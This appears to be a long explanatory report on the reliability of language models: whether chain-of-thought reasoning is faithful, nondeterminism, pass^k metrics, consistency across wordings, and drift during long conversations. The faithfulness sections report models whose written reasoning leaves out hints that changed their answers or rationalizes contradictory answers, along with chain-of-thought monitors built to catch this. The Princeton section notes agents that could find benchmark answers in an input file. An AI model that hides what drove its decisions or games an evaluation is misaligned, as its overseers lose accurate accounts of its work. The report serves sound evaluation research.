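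An unchanged answer is harder to interpret in current models. Suppose a tester changes "$3,200" to "$2,300" in the assistant's reasoning and the assistant still says no. It may have ignored the reasoning, or it may have reread the woman's message and corrected the figure. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) finds that reasoning models mostly withstand such changes but reason less efficiently afterwards, which suggests that at least some of them correct the altered reasoning. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested 13 models of very different sizes on mathematics. Inserted errors reduced the small models' accuracy by 50 to 60% and the large models' accuracy much less. Here too, the large models may have either checked the reasoning carefully or ignored it.

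Before a model writes anything, researchers can also look for its answer using a probe, a small classifier trained to read the network's internal activity. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin found that probes applied before the first word of reasoning predicted the use of a hint as well as a model judge that read the whole chain of thought. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than the judge. So information about the hint's influence was present before the reasoning began, but this does not prove that the reasoning had no effect.

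### Asking a question and its reverse

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning using ordinary factual questions instead of artificial hints or inserted errors. They asked models whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X, so exactly one answer should be yes.

In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina. It compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrote that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents, and again answered no. It answered no in 198 of 200 runs on the first question and 126 of 200 on the second. Each argument looks reasonable alone, but a model that relied on the hemispheres for the first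 question should have answered yes to the second.

The full test had 4,834 pairs, with ten answers per question. A pair counted as unfaithful only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model's answers to similar questions also had to favour yes or no by at least five points, and its errors on the less accurately answered question had to be in that direction. These conditions exclude most chance disagreement.

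| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 0.04% |

The lowest figure represents two pairs. Earlier versions of the study reported rates of 3.2 to 19.6%. The rates fell after the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions.

A rival explanation is that the model recalls different facts when the wording changes, and its written reasoning from those facts is faithful. For example, it might recall one release date for a film in the first question and another in the second. Arcuschin and colleagues cannot rule this out for about half of the unfaithful pairs, in which the facts changed but the type of argument did not. But in a median of 18% of the pairs, the model used the same facts and changed the argument, which different recall cannot explain.

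They also found correct answers to Putnam competition problems that depended on a plainly illogical step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one example for n = 2, which failed, then claimed that a "careful examination" ruled out every larger n. In a separate session, it judged the step invalid. This later judgement is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness, because models can often recognise errors afterwards that they did not catch while writing.

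### What an unmentioned hint shows

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns against treating a chain of thought as an explanation of the model's decision. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them this way, including 16 of 42 on medical AI. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint tests do not distinguish an unfaithful account from an incomplete one. Every written account leaves something out, because a network's computation involves far more than a few paragraphs can describe.

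In their own hint test on three small models, at least 80% of the switched answers did not mention the hint, which is the usual result. They then replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots. In many settings, more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting 60% did. The reasoning had therefore contributed to those answers even though it left out the hint. A hint can also act through the reasoning. The caseworker's note might lead the assistant to write about one job and omit the other, and the resulting sum might then produce the answer. This reasoning would count as faithful in a test that corrupts the sum, but unfaithful in a hint test. Both results would be correct, since the sum produced the answer and the note determined which sum the assistant did.

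Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains of thought per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k mentions the hint. For one model and a hint attributed to a professor, this chance reached almost 90% with 16 samples. They take the rise as a sign that the chains of thought are incomplete. But if each sample had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 independent samples would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. The woman at the welfare office sees only one explanation, so a mention in another sample does not help her. For hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, more samples made little difference.

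The objection does limit what a disclosure rate means. A rate of 30% shows that a reader who relied on the written reasoning would have missed a known influence in 70% of the cases, not that 70% of the reasoning was irrelevant. Missing the influence is still serious if it is a caseworker's prejudice.

### Tasks too hard to do without writing

METR argues instead that most planted hints are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down, so their absence from the text is unsurprising. But if a task is too hard to do without written reasoning, the necessary steps should appear in the text.

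To test this, METR wrote 131 clues, some requiring several steps to decode, such as counting the letters in a sentence and adding a number. It paired them with math problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, and asked for whole-number answers so that guessing would rarely work. METR classed a clue as needing written reasoning if the model almost never decoded it when told to answer immediately. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

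That standard is looser than the one in the hint tests. A chain of thought that attributes the numbers to a dream but shows the arithmetic would pass. The hint tests require the model to acknowledge the clue, and by that standard models were unreliable even on hard clues. The prompts also pressed the models to use the clues, which may have made their reasoning more open than usual.

METR then had another model read the reasoning and judge whether the first model had used a clue. It detected 99.3% of the runs that had used one, including nearly all of those with easy clues, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs that had not used one. If only one run in 100 used a clue, about four in five of its flags would be false alarms. METR says that simple influences, such as flattery or the use of protected characteristics in judging a CV, may leave no trace in the text.

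Newer models can solve more problems without written reasoning. System cards, in which laboratories describe their tests of new models, now report on this ability. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimates, in minutes, the difficulty of competition problems that a model can solve half the time without written reasoning. The estimate rose from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol to 30.9 minutes for Astra, though the institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. METR's argument still applies to harder tasks, but to fewer tasks than in 2025.

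OpenAI also measured how well a monitor could detect known influences from the chain of thought alone. Astra's reasoning revealed less than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, mainly because it was shorter and sometimes almost empty. On health questions testing the effect of a patient's opinion, the gap remained even when the chains were equally long. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. However, Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than its predecessor's did.

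Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model's written reasoning is a good reflection of what it does next. This helps predict an agent's actions, but reasoning can match a decision without having caused it.

Comparing $3,200 with $3,000 needs no written reasoning, so the welfare office can take little reassurance from METR's result. To find out whether the caseworker's note affected the decision, the office would have to run the case several times with the note and several times without it.

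## Different answers to the same input

Repeated runs of the woman's case can end in different decisions even when the input is the same. One cause is sampling, which developers use on purpose. The other is rounding in the computer's arithmetic, which can change an answer even at temperature zero.

### Sampling and rounding

Sampling relies on a random number generator, a program that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long series of random-looking numbers. The same seed always produces the same series, and therefore the same draws. A temperature of zero removes the draws. In practice, runs still differ even with a fixed seed or a temperature of zero. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the sampling but not the small numerical differences that arise on a shared server.

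Those differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the second 4 then gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model does an enormous number of additions for each token, and their order can affect the result in the same way.

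Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He, argues that the order of addition usually varies because of changes in the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together to save time. Each core of the chip can work through a whole sum alone when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine the parts, which changes the order. The woman's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server, even though none of their text enters her conversation. Many engineers had assumed that the order varies because graphics chips do many additions at once and combine them in whatever order they finish. The paper argues that this is rarely the reason, since a chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly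 the same result each time.

Some systems have further causes of variation. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that some software libraries use operations whose order depends on which core finishes first. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks. According to *DiFR* (2025), the other requests in a batch can affect which subnetworks process a token, because each subnetwork has limited capacity.

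Rounding changes a probability very slightly, so it matters mainly when two tokens are nearly tied. It would not overturn a 70% to 20% preference for $3,000 over $3,500. But a near tie earlier in the reply, perhaps between two ways of starting a sentence, could lead to different text, and the model would calculate the probabilities for the limit from that text. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how rounding differences pass from layer to layer and token to token until they change the output.

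He tested this by giving a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, so the experiment doesn't show how often the facts varied.

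The fix is to make the software add in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the server ran more slowly. In a separate test on a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved routine. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later reduced the extra time to about 34%. It also describes *LLM-42*, which generates text at normal speed, checks it and redoes any part that fails the check. The operator can apply this method only to requests that need repeatable answers, so the extra time depends on the number of those requests.

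The fix guarantees identical results only on the same hardware and software, and a company may run the same model on several kinds of chip. A welfare office that rents its model from such a company can't install the fix itself. It may not even be able to set the temperature, since many reasoning models don't allow it.

### Success in one run or in every run

Programmers often measure a model by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds. This is useful when a test can pick out the program that works. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, for jobs such as customer service where nobody picks out the best attempt. If each run at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then for that task:

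pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A test's score is the average over its tasks. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. The first always solves the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest, while the second has a 90% chance of solving each task.

| | Accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 90% of tasks | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Solves every task with probability 0.9 | 90% | 0.9999 | 0.66 | 0.43 |

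A tester doesn't know p and has to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs at a task succeed, the estimate is:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, so the formula gives the share of groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With four successes in five runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 6/10, or 0.60. Squaring the observed success rate would give 0.64. That method overestimates pass^2 on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the square by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. The matching estimate for pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

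τ-bench simulates customer service for an online shop and an airline. The agent talks to a customer, looks up records and makes changes, and it succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state and its replies contain the required information. GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of runs on the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If every task had carried the same 61% chance, pass^8 would have been 2% (0.61⁸), so the model must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. A second language model plays the customer and may phrase the same request differently in each run. Pass^k on τ-bench therefore also reflects how well the agent copes with changes in wording.

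Newer agents still show a wide gap. On *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that make changes in software products, Kimi-K3 succeeded in 74% of runs, the highest rate of 11 models. It solved 88% of the tasks in at least one of three runs (pass@3) and 59% in all three (pass^3), so its results were mixed on 29% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 had mixed results on 25%.

### The Princeton reliability study

Pass^k combines ability and consistency in one number. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton University study, tries to separate them. Drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, it divides reliability into four dimensions and twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1. The last column gives the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents on the study's online dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

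| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs at a task all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Action mix | Whether runs use the same types of action | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Action order | Whether runs take actions in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | How steady cost and time are across runs | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal | 0.81–1.00 |
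| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats or tool names change, relative to normal | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Wording | Accuracy on paraphrased instructions, relative to normal | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | How often a success has higher confidence than a failure (0.5 is chance) | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome | 0.43–0.84 |
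| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the violations | 0.39–0.88 |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

They tested models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. From the 50 τ-bench airline tasks, they kept 26 because earlier research had found errors in the rest. The protocol called for five runs per task. They set the temperature to zero where they could, so that sampling would not cause the variation. Some of the variation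 may still have come from outside the model, since GAIA agents search the live web and τ-bench agents interact with a simulated customer.

The outcome metric starts from the variance of a result that is either success or failure, p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives the score for one task:

1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25 = (2p − 1)²

The final score is the mean over all tasks. The model that always solves the same 90% of tasks scores 1, and the one with a 90% chance of solving each task scores 0.64. A model that always fails also scores 1. Using few runs inflates the score, because runs can agree by luck. On tasks the model solves half the time, the true score is 0, but the expected score is 0.20 with five runs and 0.33 with three.

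The study's first version had a mistake in this formula that gave zero to every task without a unanimous result. As a result, *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of that version, reported outcome consistency of 30 to 75%. Four readers spotted the mistake, and the corrected range is 55 to 87%. The researchers also blocked three ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including an input file that contained them.

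Their main conclusion is that two years of rapid gains in accuracy have brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and almost not at all on GAIA. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists the model's consistency as 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Calibration improved in newer models, but many still could not identify which tasks they had failed. Newer models also broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

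The conclusion about consistency depends heavily on how failures count towards the outcome score. The agent with the lowest accuracy, 16.7%, scored 0.80, while one with an accuracy of 50.3% scored 0.55. The same effect appears in the τ-bench results on three of Princeton's pages, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The published figures fit three runs per task, although the protocol specifies five. With three runs, a task with mixed results scores 1/9, so one can calculate the number of tasks of each kind from the scores.

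| Model | Accuracy | Outcome score | Tasks always right | Mixed | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 18 or 19 | 5 | 2 or 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 12 or 13 | 6 | 7 or 8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 1 to 3 | 7 | 16 to 18 |

The outcome score hardly changed from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, because the number of tasks with mixed results fell by only one. But the share of tasks that the model solved every time, its pass^3, rose from about half to about 70%, which would be a large gain in reliability for a welfare office. The researchers designed the outcome score to be independent of accuracy, and it is useful for comparing two equally accurate models. It is a poor guide to progress when a newer model consistently solves tasks that the older one consistently failed.

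It may also partly explain another finding, that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones. The researchers suggest that large models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. A small model can also score well on consistency by failing the same hard tasks every time.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of metrics is partly subjective and that reliability might matter less if accuracy became high enough, which they think means 99.9 to 99.999% for high-stakes autonomous work. They note that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the last. The study used only two benchmarks, with one set of agent software for each, and does not cover models released since May 2026.

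### How many runs a test needs

Suppose the office wants to know how often its assistant gets the woman's case right. If the true success rate is p, the number of runs needed for a margin of error m, at the usual 95% level, is roughly:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

| True success rate | ±10 points | ±5 points | ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96 runs | 384 runs | 9,604 runs |
| 90% | 35 runs | 138 runs | 3,457 runs |

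The formula breaks down when every run succeeds, because the estimated variance is then zero. The tester can instead solve (1 − f)^n = 0.05 for f, the failure rate at which n successes in a row would have only a 5% chance. This puts the highest plausible failure rate at about 45% after five straight successes, 10% after 30 and 1% after 299.

Fewer runs are enough to discover that answers vary at all. If one run in five gives a limit of $3,500 and the rest give $3,000, two runs will disagree only 32% of the time. Five runs will reveal a disagreement 67% of the time, and 14 runs about 96%. The office should spread the runs over a normal working day, because server load affects the rounding.

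Suppose each of the two models with 90% accuracy attempts 100 tasks once. The margin of error for accuracy is about ±6 points for both. Running each task four times reduces it to about ±3 points for the model that has a 90% chance on every task. It stays at ±6 for the model that always solves the same tasks, because the extra runs only repeat the first result. With 400 runs, running 400 different tasks once each therefore measures accuracy at least as precisely as running 100 tasks four times, but single runs can't measure consistency.

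Treating all 400 runs as independent would make the second model's margin look half as wide as it is. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) avoids this mistake when it compares two agents. It draws tasks at random from the test, allowing repeats, and keeps all the runs of each task together. It then recalculates the difference between the agents, repeats the process 10,000 times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

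### When variation is harmless or useful

Different wording does no harm if the meaning is the same. An assistant may write "You do not qualify" in one run and "Your household is not eligible" in another, so a test of consistency should compare decisions rather than text. Taking different steps to the same decision is also often harmless, for example when an agent looks up the income before the rule in one run and after it in another. The differences matter more if an auditor has to follow what the agent did.

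Some tasks need variety. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a creative writing assistant would be terrible if it produced the same story every time. They also argue that people can tolerate more variation in a coding assistant, whose suggestions they review, than in an agent that acts alone.

Variation is also useful when something, such as a proof checker, can pick out a correct answer from many attempts. Even without a checker, a majority vote can help. If each run has an independent 90% chance of making a correct yes-or-no decision, the majority is right 97% of the time with three runs and 99% with five. Voting doesn't help the model that always fails the same 10% of cases, although the office could identify those cases and send them to its staff.

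Disagreement between runs is also a sign that the model may be guessing, and semantic entropy uses it to detect some false answers. If the office made its assistant fully repeatable, it would lose that warning unless it sampled extra answers in the background. But it could reproduce a disputed decision exactly, and two households that submitted identical forms would get the same answer, whether right or wrong.

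## Answers that change with wording or contradict one another

People with the same question rarely type the same words. One applicant writes "Do I qualify for the payment?", another writes "can i get this money", and a third asks in Spanish. An assistant could give the same answer every time it receives the same wording and still approve one household while refusing another in identical circumstances.

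Agreement between repeated runs is therefore not enough. An answer should also stay the same when the wording, order of options, format or language of a question changes but its meaning does not. Answers to related questions should be logically consistent too. If the assistant tells the woman she doesn't qualify, it must not also deny that she is ineligible. *Taxonomy of LLM Consistency Issues* likewise separates paraphrase inconsistency from logical inconsistency. To isolate either one, a tester has to ask each question in a new conversation, because earlier messages can influence later answers.

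### Changes that should make no difference

A language model calculates its probabilities from the exact tokens in its input, so rewording a question can change the answer. Training on many wordings tends to make the answers more consistent but doesn't guarantee that they match. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar et al., 2023) changed only the layout of prompts, such as spacing and separators. In the most extreme case, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, now an old model, differed by 76 percentage points between layouts of the same task. Typical gaps were smaller.

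Models can also favour an option because it comes first or last, or because its label is A. The language of the question can change the answer too, since a model may have seen the income limit on hundreds of English pages and hardly any Spanish ones. *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi et al., 2023) found that larger models were more accurate in most languages, but their answers were no more consistent across languages.

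Answers can vary between runs even when the wording stays the same, so a tester should run each wording many times and compare how often each answer appears. If the wrong limit appears in 10 of 50 runs with one wording and 30 of 50 with the other, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### Checking that two questions mean the same

Some changes to a question always preserve its meaning, such as reversing the options "yes" and "no" or swapping the labels A and B. A program can make these changes without anyone checking the result. Rewording a question can accidentally change its meaning. For example, "Does a household qualify if it earns up to $3,000?" and "Does a household qualify if it earns less than $3,000?" look like paraphrases, but they treat a household that earns exactly $3,000 differently. If an assistant gave different answers to them, the tester could be at fault.

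Similar wording is a poor guide to similar meaning. *PAWS* (Zhang et al., 2019), a collection of sentence pairs for testing paraphrase detectors, includes pairs that share nearly all their words but differ in meaning, like "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Testers usually ask people to compare the two versions of a question, or ask a language model whether each implies the other, which is how semantic entropy groups answers. To check a question translated into another language, they can have someone translate it back and compare the result with the original. A model that checks paraphrases may miss the same distinction as the model under test, so people should review at least a sample. Testers should also remove ambiguous questions, which inflated the rates in early versions of Arcuschin and colleagues' test of reversed questions.

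### Rules that related answers must obey

If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and a tester can tell this without knowing which one. The table applies this idea to the benefits assistant.

| Rule | Questions | Answers that break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Does she qualify? Is she ineligible? | No to both |
| Direction | Does she qualify on $3,200 a month? On $3,300? | No, then yes |
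| Part and whole | How likely is she to receive a payment this month? This year? | 40%, then 30% |
| Ranking | Which application is more urgent: A or B, B or C, A or C? | A, then B, then C |

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri et al., 2023) proposed consistency rules for tasks in which people cannot easily judge the answers. The researchers found a chess engine that gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record. GPT-4's forecasts also showed a sports record getting worse over time, which is impossible.

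A later paper from an overlapping team, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024), measures the size of a violation by the profit a trader could make from it. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that parliament will raise the income limit this year and a 60% chance that it won't. A bettor relying on those forecasts should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the limit rises and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. A trader who sells the bettor both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1, making 20 cents whatever parliament does.

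The simple sum treats every two-point excess alike. Paleka and colleagues use a logarithmic scoring rule instead of tickets, which makes disagreements near certainty count for more. If the model gives probability a to a claim and b to its negation, the guaranteed profit is:

Violation = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

The violation is zero when a and b add up to 1. Probabilities of 50% and 52% give a violation of 0.0004, while 99% and 3% give about 0.0055, roughly 14 times as much, although both pairs add up to 102%. The larger violation makes sense because the second answer puts the chance that the claim is false at 3%, three times the 1% implied by the first.

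A model's rankings are inconsistent if it picks A over B, B over C and C over A, because no order of priority fits those choices. *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, part of the documentation for the software package PrefGraph, describes a test of GPT-4o-mini on five kinds of office decision, including sorting support requests and security alerts. Each kind had five possible actions. In each of 50 cases, the model chose from 15 menus, each listing some of the actions, under each of five prompt styles, making 3,750 choices at temperature zero. A combination of case and prompt style passed if no chain of choices led back to its start.

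Between 74% and 92% of the combinations passed, depending on the kind of decision. Alerts had the highest pass rate, perhaps because their actions have a natural order of severity. In the worst group, adding a third option often reversed the model's choice between the first two. A pass rate means little without the rate for random choices, which depends on the number of options. Tossing a coin for each pair produces a consistent ranking of three options 75% of the time, but of five options only about 12% of the time (120 of the 1,024 possible patterns of choices are consistent rankings).

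The researchers then repeated every menu 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. Only 8 to 12% of menus produced mixed choices, so PrefGraph attributes the contradictions to the model's settled preferences, not to chance. Repeating the same menu would rarely have exposed these contradictions. No prompt style worked for every kind of decision. One that asked for a decision tree scored 100% on procurement but 60% on another kind of decision. These rates come from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and may not apply to current models.

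### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a test that combines repeated runs with changes to the question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 elementary prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed prompt and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. In one prompt, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

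The main score extends pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, from single prompts to families. A model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly in all four runs, which takes 16 correct responses. Of the 18 models tested, the top five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly in a single run but passed only 85.8% of families on average (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Faisal names GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader. The same five models scored 100% on a version of the family score that accepts one success in four runs, so they could do the tasks but not every time.

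If a model had an independent 97% chance of success on each response, it would pass only about 61% of families (0.97¹⁶). The actual average is much higher, so the errors must cluster in a minority of families. Clustered errors are better for users than scattered ones, because a company can discover and avoid a type of question that its model handles badly. Weaker models did far worse. Among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the lowest family score was 18.6%, although all 12 scored at least 98.5% when one success in four was enough.

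Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, gives a breakdown from the technical report, in which misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% and miscounted objects 23%. Prompts with pictures make up 58% of the exam, which explains some of the imbalance. But longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text, which suggests that the models misread the image and then reasoned from that mistake. A benefits assistant that accepts photographs of payslips would be more prone to such errors than one that takes typed figures.

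The family score does not show whether a family failed because the model missed one prompt in one run by chance or because it gets one variation wrong every time. A variation with different objects is also a new question with its own answer, so a model can fail it without contradicting itself. Small differences between models may be due to chance, since with 136 families the margin of error for a score near 86% is about ±6 points.

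These scores don't estimate how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues chose prompts that models had already failed. They wrote the seeds in May and June 2026 and ran each one four times on five models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They kept a seed only if at least one of the 20 responses was wrong. If every model has a 99% chance of answering a seed correctly on each run, the seed has an 18% chance of producing at least one error in 20 responses. If the chance of a correct answer is 80%, that figure rises to 99%, so harder seeds are far more likely to end up in the exam.

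Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd in a model of such ability. The resulting exam is good for tracking whether developers are fixing known weaknesses, but a welfare office would need a random sample of its applicants' questions to measure its own assistant's error rate.

### AA-Symmetry

AA-Symmetry, a test from Artificial Analysis, checks whether a model's decision changes when the same question is put differently. At its launch in November 2026, the test had 120 questions with 440 variations in all (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The variations reorder the options, swap their labels or negate a yes-or-no question. The test is part of an index for decision models, the multiple-choice systems also covered by the Decision Score. Companies use these models for quick, cheap judgements, such as which team should handle a complaint.

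The current version, 1.1, also rewords options. Artificial Analysis gives a question zero if the most probable option changes between forms. Otherwise, it converts the probability p of that option into a distance above chance, where K is the number of options:

r = (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

Score = 1 − (highest r − lowest r)

Suppose a decision model assesses the woman's case in three forms: the original question, the same question with the options reversed, and the question "Is this household ineligible?" It gives probabilities of 95%, 90% and 80% that she does not qualify. With two options, the values of r are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, so the score is 0.7. If the last probability had been 45%, the model's answer would have changed to "qualifies" and the score would have been zero. The formula does not use the income limit or the correct decision.

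Mammoth 27B led at launch with 96 points, followed by Elephant 9B with 93. Mammoth 27B kept to one answer across all the forms of a question 99% of the time. Clef managed this on only 67% of questions, GLiDE v1.2 on 88% and Drex Max v1.1 on 91%. Artificial Analysis' *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1* (2026) ranks Snap 1.3 first on version 1.1 with 92 points, ahead of Bison 31B with 89. Snap 1.3's predecessor, Snap 1.2, scored 81.

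The same article reports that Snap 1.3 was consistent on 69% of questions, up from 53%. The model must have kept the same choice on at least 92% of questions, because it scored 92 points and every changed choice scores zero. The 69% is therefore a stricter measure, which presumably also requires the model's confidence to stay nearly constant. This matters to a company that acts only on answers above a certain confidence, because a drop in confidence from 95% to 80% could send one household to a member of staff while an identical household gets an automatic decision.

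### Consistent answers that are wrong

The leading models at launch, Mammoth 27B and Elephant 9B, scored high because they often chose "I don't know" with high confidence in every form of the question. Such answers are consistent and may be honest, but they leave the question unanswered. A model that chose "I don't know" every time with the same confidence would score 100.

A confidently wrong model can also pass every check in the table. If the assistant has learned a false income limit of $3,500, it will tell the woman in both English and Spanish that she qualifies, deny that she is ineligible, and approve every lower income too. These answers are consistent because they follow from the same false limit.

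Snap 1.3 shows that consistency can improve while accuracy falls. It scored 11 points higher than Snap 1.2 on AA-Symmetry, but its accuracy fell from 9% to 2% on another part of the index, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions with an option to decline. Snap 1.3 attempted only 22% of these questions, compared with 50% for Snap 1.2, so its wrong answers also fell, from about 41% of all questions to 20%. Of the questions it attempted, it got about 9% right, down from 18%.

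Paleka and colleagues found that models with more coherent forecasts also tended to forecast more accurately. A coherence test is therefore useful for forecasts whose outcomes may not be known for years. The link would weaken if developers optimised for the test, because forecasts can easily be made coherent without becoming more accurate. For example, dividing each probability by their sum turns the impossible 60% and 60% into 50% and 50%. The new pair passes the negation check but uses no new information about what parliament will do.

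## Change during a long conversation

People often exchange dozens of messages with an assistant in one conversation, and earlier messages can affect later answers. The model's weights stay fixed, unlike when a supplier replaces the model, but the program feeds the whole conversation back in at every turn, so the model calculates its fortieth reply from a very different input than its first.

That input contains the office's instructions, everything the woman typed and everything the assistant generated, including its mistakes. If the conversation grows too long, the program may drop old messages or replace them with a summary that might omit that the household has three members. Four kinds of change can result.

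| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Worse retrieval | The woman gave her household size early on, but the assistant picks up a different figure from later in the conversation. |
| Fading instructions | The office told the assistant to quote the rule with every decision, and after thirty messages it stops. |
| Uncorrected assumptions | The assistant assumes a household of two and keeps using that figure after the woman mentions her second child. |
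| Shift in persona or goal | The assistant starts out applying the rules and ends up looking for reasons to approve her. |

### The same question at turn 1 and turn 40

If an assistant correctly answers no to a question at turn 1 and wrongly answers yes to the same question at turn 40, the change may not be drift, because answers also vary from run to run.

To rule out chance, the office has to ask the question several times at both points. It can save the conversation after turn 39, make copies and ask the question once in each copy, so no answer influences another. It then asks the same question in an equal number of new conversations. Nothing in the 39 turns should change the correct answer.

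If the error rate is 10% at turn 1 and 30% at turn 40, with n runs at each point, the margin of error for the difference is:

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / n + 0.3 × 0.7 / n)

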